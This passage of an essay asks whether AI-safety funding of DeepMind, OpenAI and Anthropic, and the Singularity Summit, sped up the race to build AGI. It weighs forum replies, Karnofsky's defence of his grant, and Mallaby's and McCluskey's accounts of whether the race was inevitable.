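In a July post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to*, Remmelt (2023) asked what would have happened if people worried about AI hadn't supported the labs. He listed Tallinn's and Musk's money for DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI, and investments in Anthropic by Tallinn, Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which put in $500 million. He listed the Summit separately, as indirect help, along with careers advice and the 2015 conference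 that Musk attended. He suggested starting with the grants, because talk about indirect help easily becomes vague.

The replies focused on the OpenAI grant. Ryan Greenblatt thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because it came with a seat on OpenAI's board. He wrote that if the grant made the race 0.001% faster but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment (getting an AI's goals to match what people want), that would be "an amazingly good trade", though he believed the real speed-up was far larger. Nick Laing answered that the harm from even a 0.1% speed-up would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra attention to alignment, but he was so uncertain that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

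Over the 20 years that DeepMind's founders expected AGI to take, 0.1% is about a week and 0.001% is less than two hours. So Laing was saying that losing one week of warning might outweigh a modest but real improvement in how one of the leading labs behaved. That seems like a lot of weight to give a week, but neither man had a way to work out how much it should get.

Greenblatt also thought people mattered much more than money. He guessed that employees who had joined OpenAI because they cared about humanity's long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and said this was more than most people he talked to would estimate. Only some of those employees were there because of the grant.

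In Hagey's biography, Thiel warns Altman that Yudkowsky's ideas had taken hold of half of OpenAI's staff. Greenblatt's claim is almost the opposite. If he is right, many of the same people were a large part of the reason OpenAI moved so fast. Both could be true, since someone can spend five years improving a company's models and then try to stop it from releasing them.

The science journalist Adam Becker makes a different complaint in *More Everything Forever*, arguing that the future Silicon Valley hopes for, in which AI frees people from their biological limits and humanity spreads through space, is implausible and morally dubious (Science News, *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*). The book starts with Yudkowsky's ideas, as Farrell (2025) notes in a review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Hendrix's (2025) interview with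 Becker, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, opens with the charge that "dangerous and unscientific ideas" are driving the industry's leaders.

Someone who agrees with Becker might blame the Summit more for giving such ideas a respectable platform than for one introduction. This has some merit, though Thiel and Kurzweil held their views before the first Summit, and sceptics spoke there too. Becker's criticism is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the institute hastened AGI, because if superintelligence is part of the fantasy, nobody can have brought it closer.

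### Were the alternatives worse?

One defence of the risk advocates is that somebody was going to build AGI, so it was better for the builders to take the danger seriously. Karnofsky, who made the OpenAI grant, made a similar argument in an interview that one of Remmelt's readers quoted. He agreed that faster progress is bad if nothing else changes, since it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have done similar work, and he said that whether it had done net harm was "highly debatable". He was hardly neutral, since it was his grant and his wife had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

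There is a fairly good case that DeepMind was a good influence, at least at the beginning. Without it, the leading laboratories of the early 2010s would have belonged to companies like Google, Facebook and Baidu, whose interest in AI had more to do with their products. DeepMind's founders also gave up a larger personal payout, partly to get safety promises from Google.

The promised ethics board met only once. Yascha Mounk, interviewing Mallaby in 2026, noted that OpenAI's founders meant it to be really safe and that Anthropic then split off from it. Each lab's founders may have been right that they would be more careful than the people they distrusted, but each new lab also gave the existing ones another reason to hurry.

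McCluskey's review gives the example of ChatGPT's release. Before it, the labs seem to have been fairly cautious about releasing new models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Once the public had taken to it, in Mallaby's words, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Hassabis had wanted AGI to come from a single careful project, but he now felt he had to compete.

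The defence holds only if the founders can stay careful when a competitor isn't. DeepMind had little competition in its first three years, so we can't tell from that period whether its founders could.

### Was a race coming anyway?

The other defence is that the Summit changed little because companies would have raced to build AGI anyway. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, according to McCluskey, who is "not convinced".

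He doubts that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible for American companies to hold back, mainly because the biography itself shows Altman and Musk setting off the race for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with China. He isn't sure whether that claim is Mallaby's or Hassabis's. He adds that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

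The nuclear treaties show that enemies can cooperate, but they are an imperfect precedent for AGI. Governments signed the main one in 1968, more than twenty years into the arms race, and it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without eliminating them. It also relied on inspectors watching for uranium and plutonium, whereas in 2015 a company could start an AGI project with ten researchers and some rented computers.

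McCluskey's argument is stronger when he points to particular people. A quarrel at a party and a false rumour both seem to have made the race worse, and either could easily not have happened. But that doesn't show that the race was avoidable. If many different events could have started it, removing one or two would only have changed when it started and who took part. Google, Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind were already bidding for Hinton in December 2012, and the Summit had nothing to do with the first three.

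However, that contest was for researchers who could improve products. It isn't obvious that Google and Baidu would have started an open race to build AGI on their own. They might have spent the 2010s improving translation, advertising and image search, and only later noticed how general the same methods were. DeepMind's founders had said from the start that they wanted to build AGI, and OpenAI's founders said the same in response. The Summit probably hastened this open pursuit of AGI more than it hastened progress in neural networks.

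Yudkowsky and Soares think it is fairly easy to predict that somebody will eventually build something the laws of physics allow, but very hard to predict when. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for a thousand years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the future, but by the same reasoning, somebody would have tried to build AGI even without the Summit, and nobody can say with much confidence how many months sooner it happened because of the conference.

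It is also unclear what people would have done with the extra months. Yudkowsky and Soares say that research on making AI safe moved much more slowly than AI itself, and they describe their institute's previous efforts as failures. Another year or two of the same research might not have helped much. Computers would also have kept getting cheaper, so a company that discovered in 2022 what DeepMind and OpenAI discovered earlier could have caught up quickly, with less time between the first impressive results and the dangerous ones. But governments and the public have taken AI much more seriously since ChatGPT, and a slower race after that would have given them longer to act.
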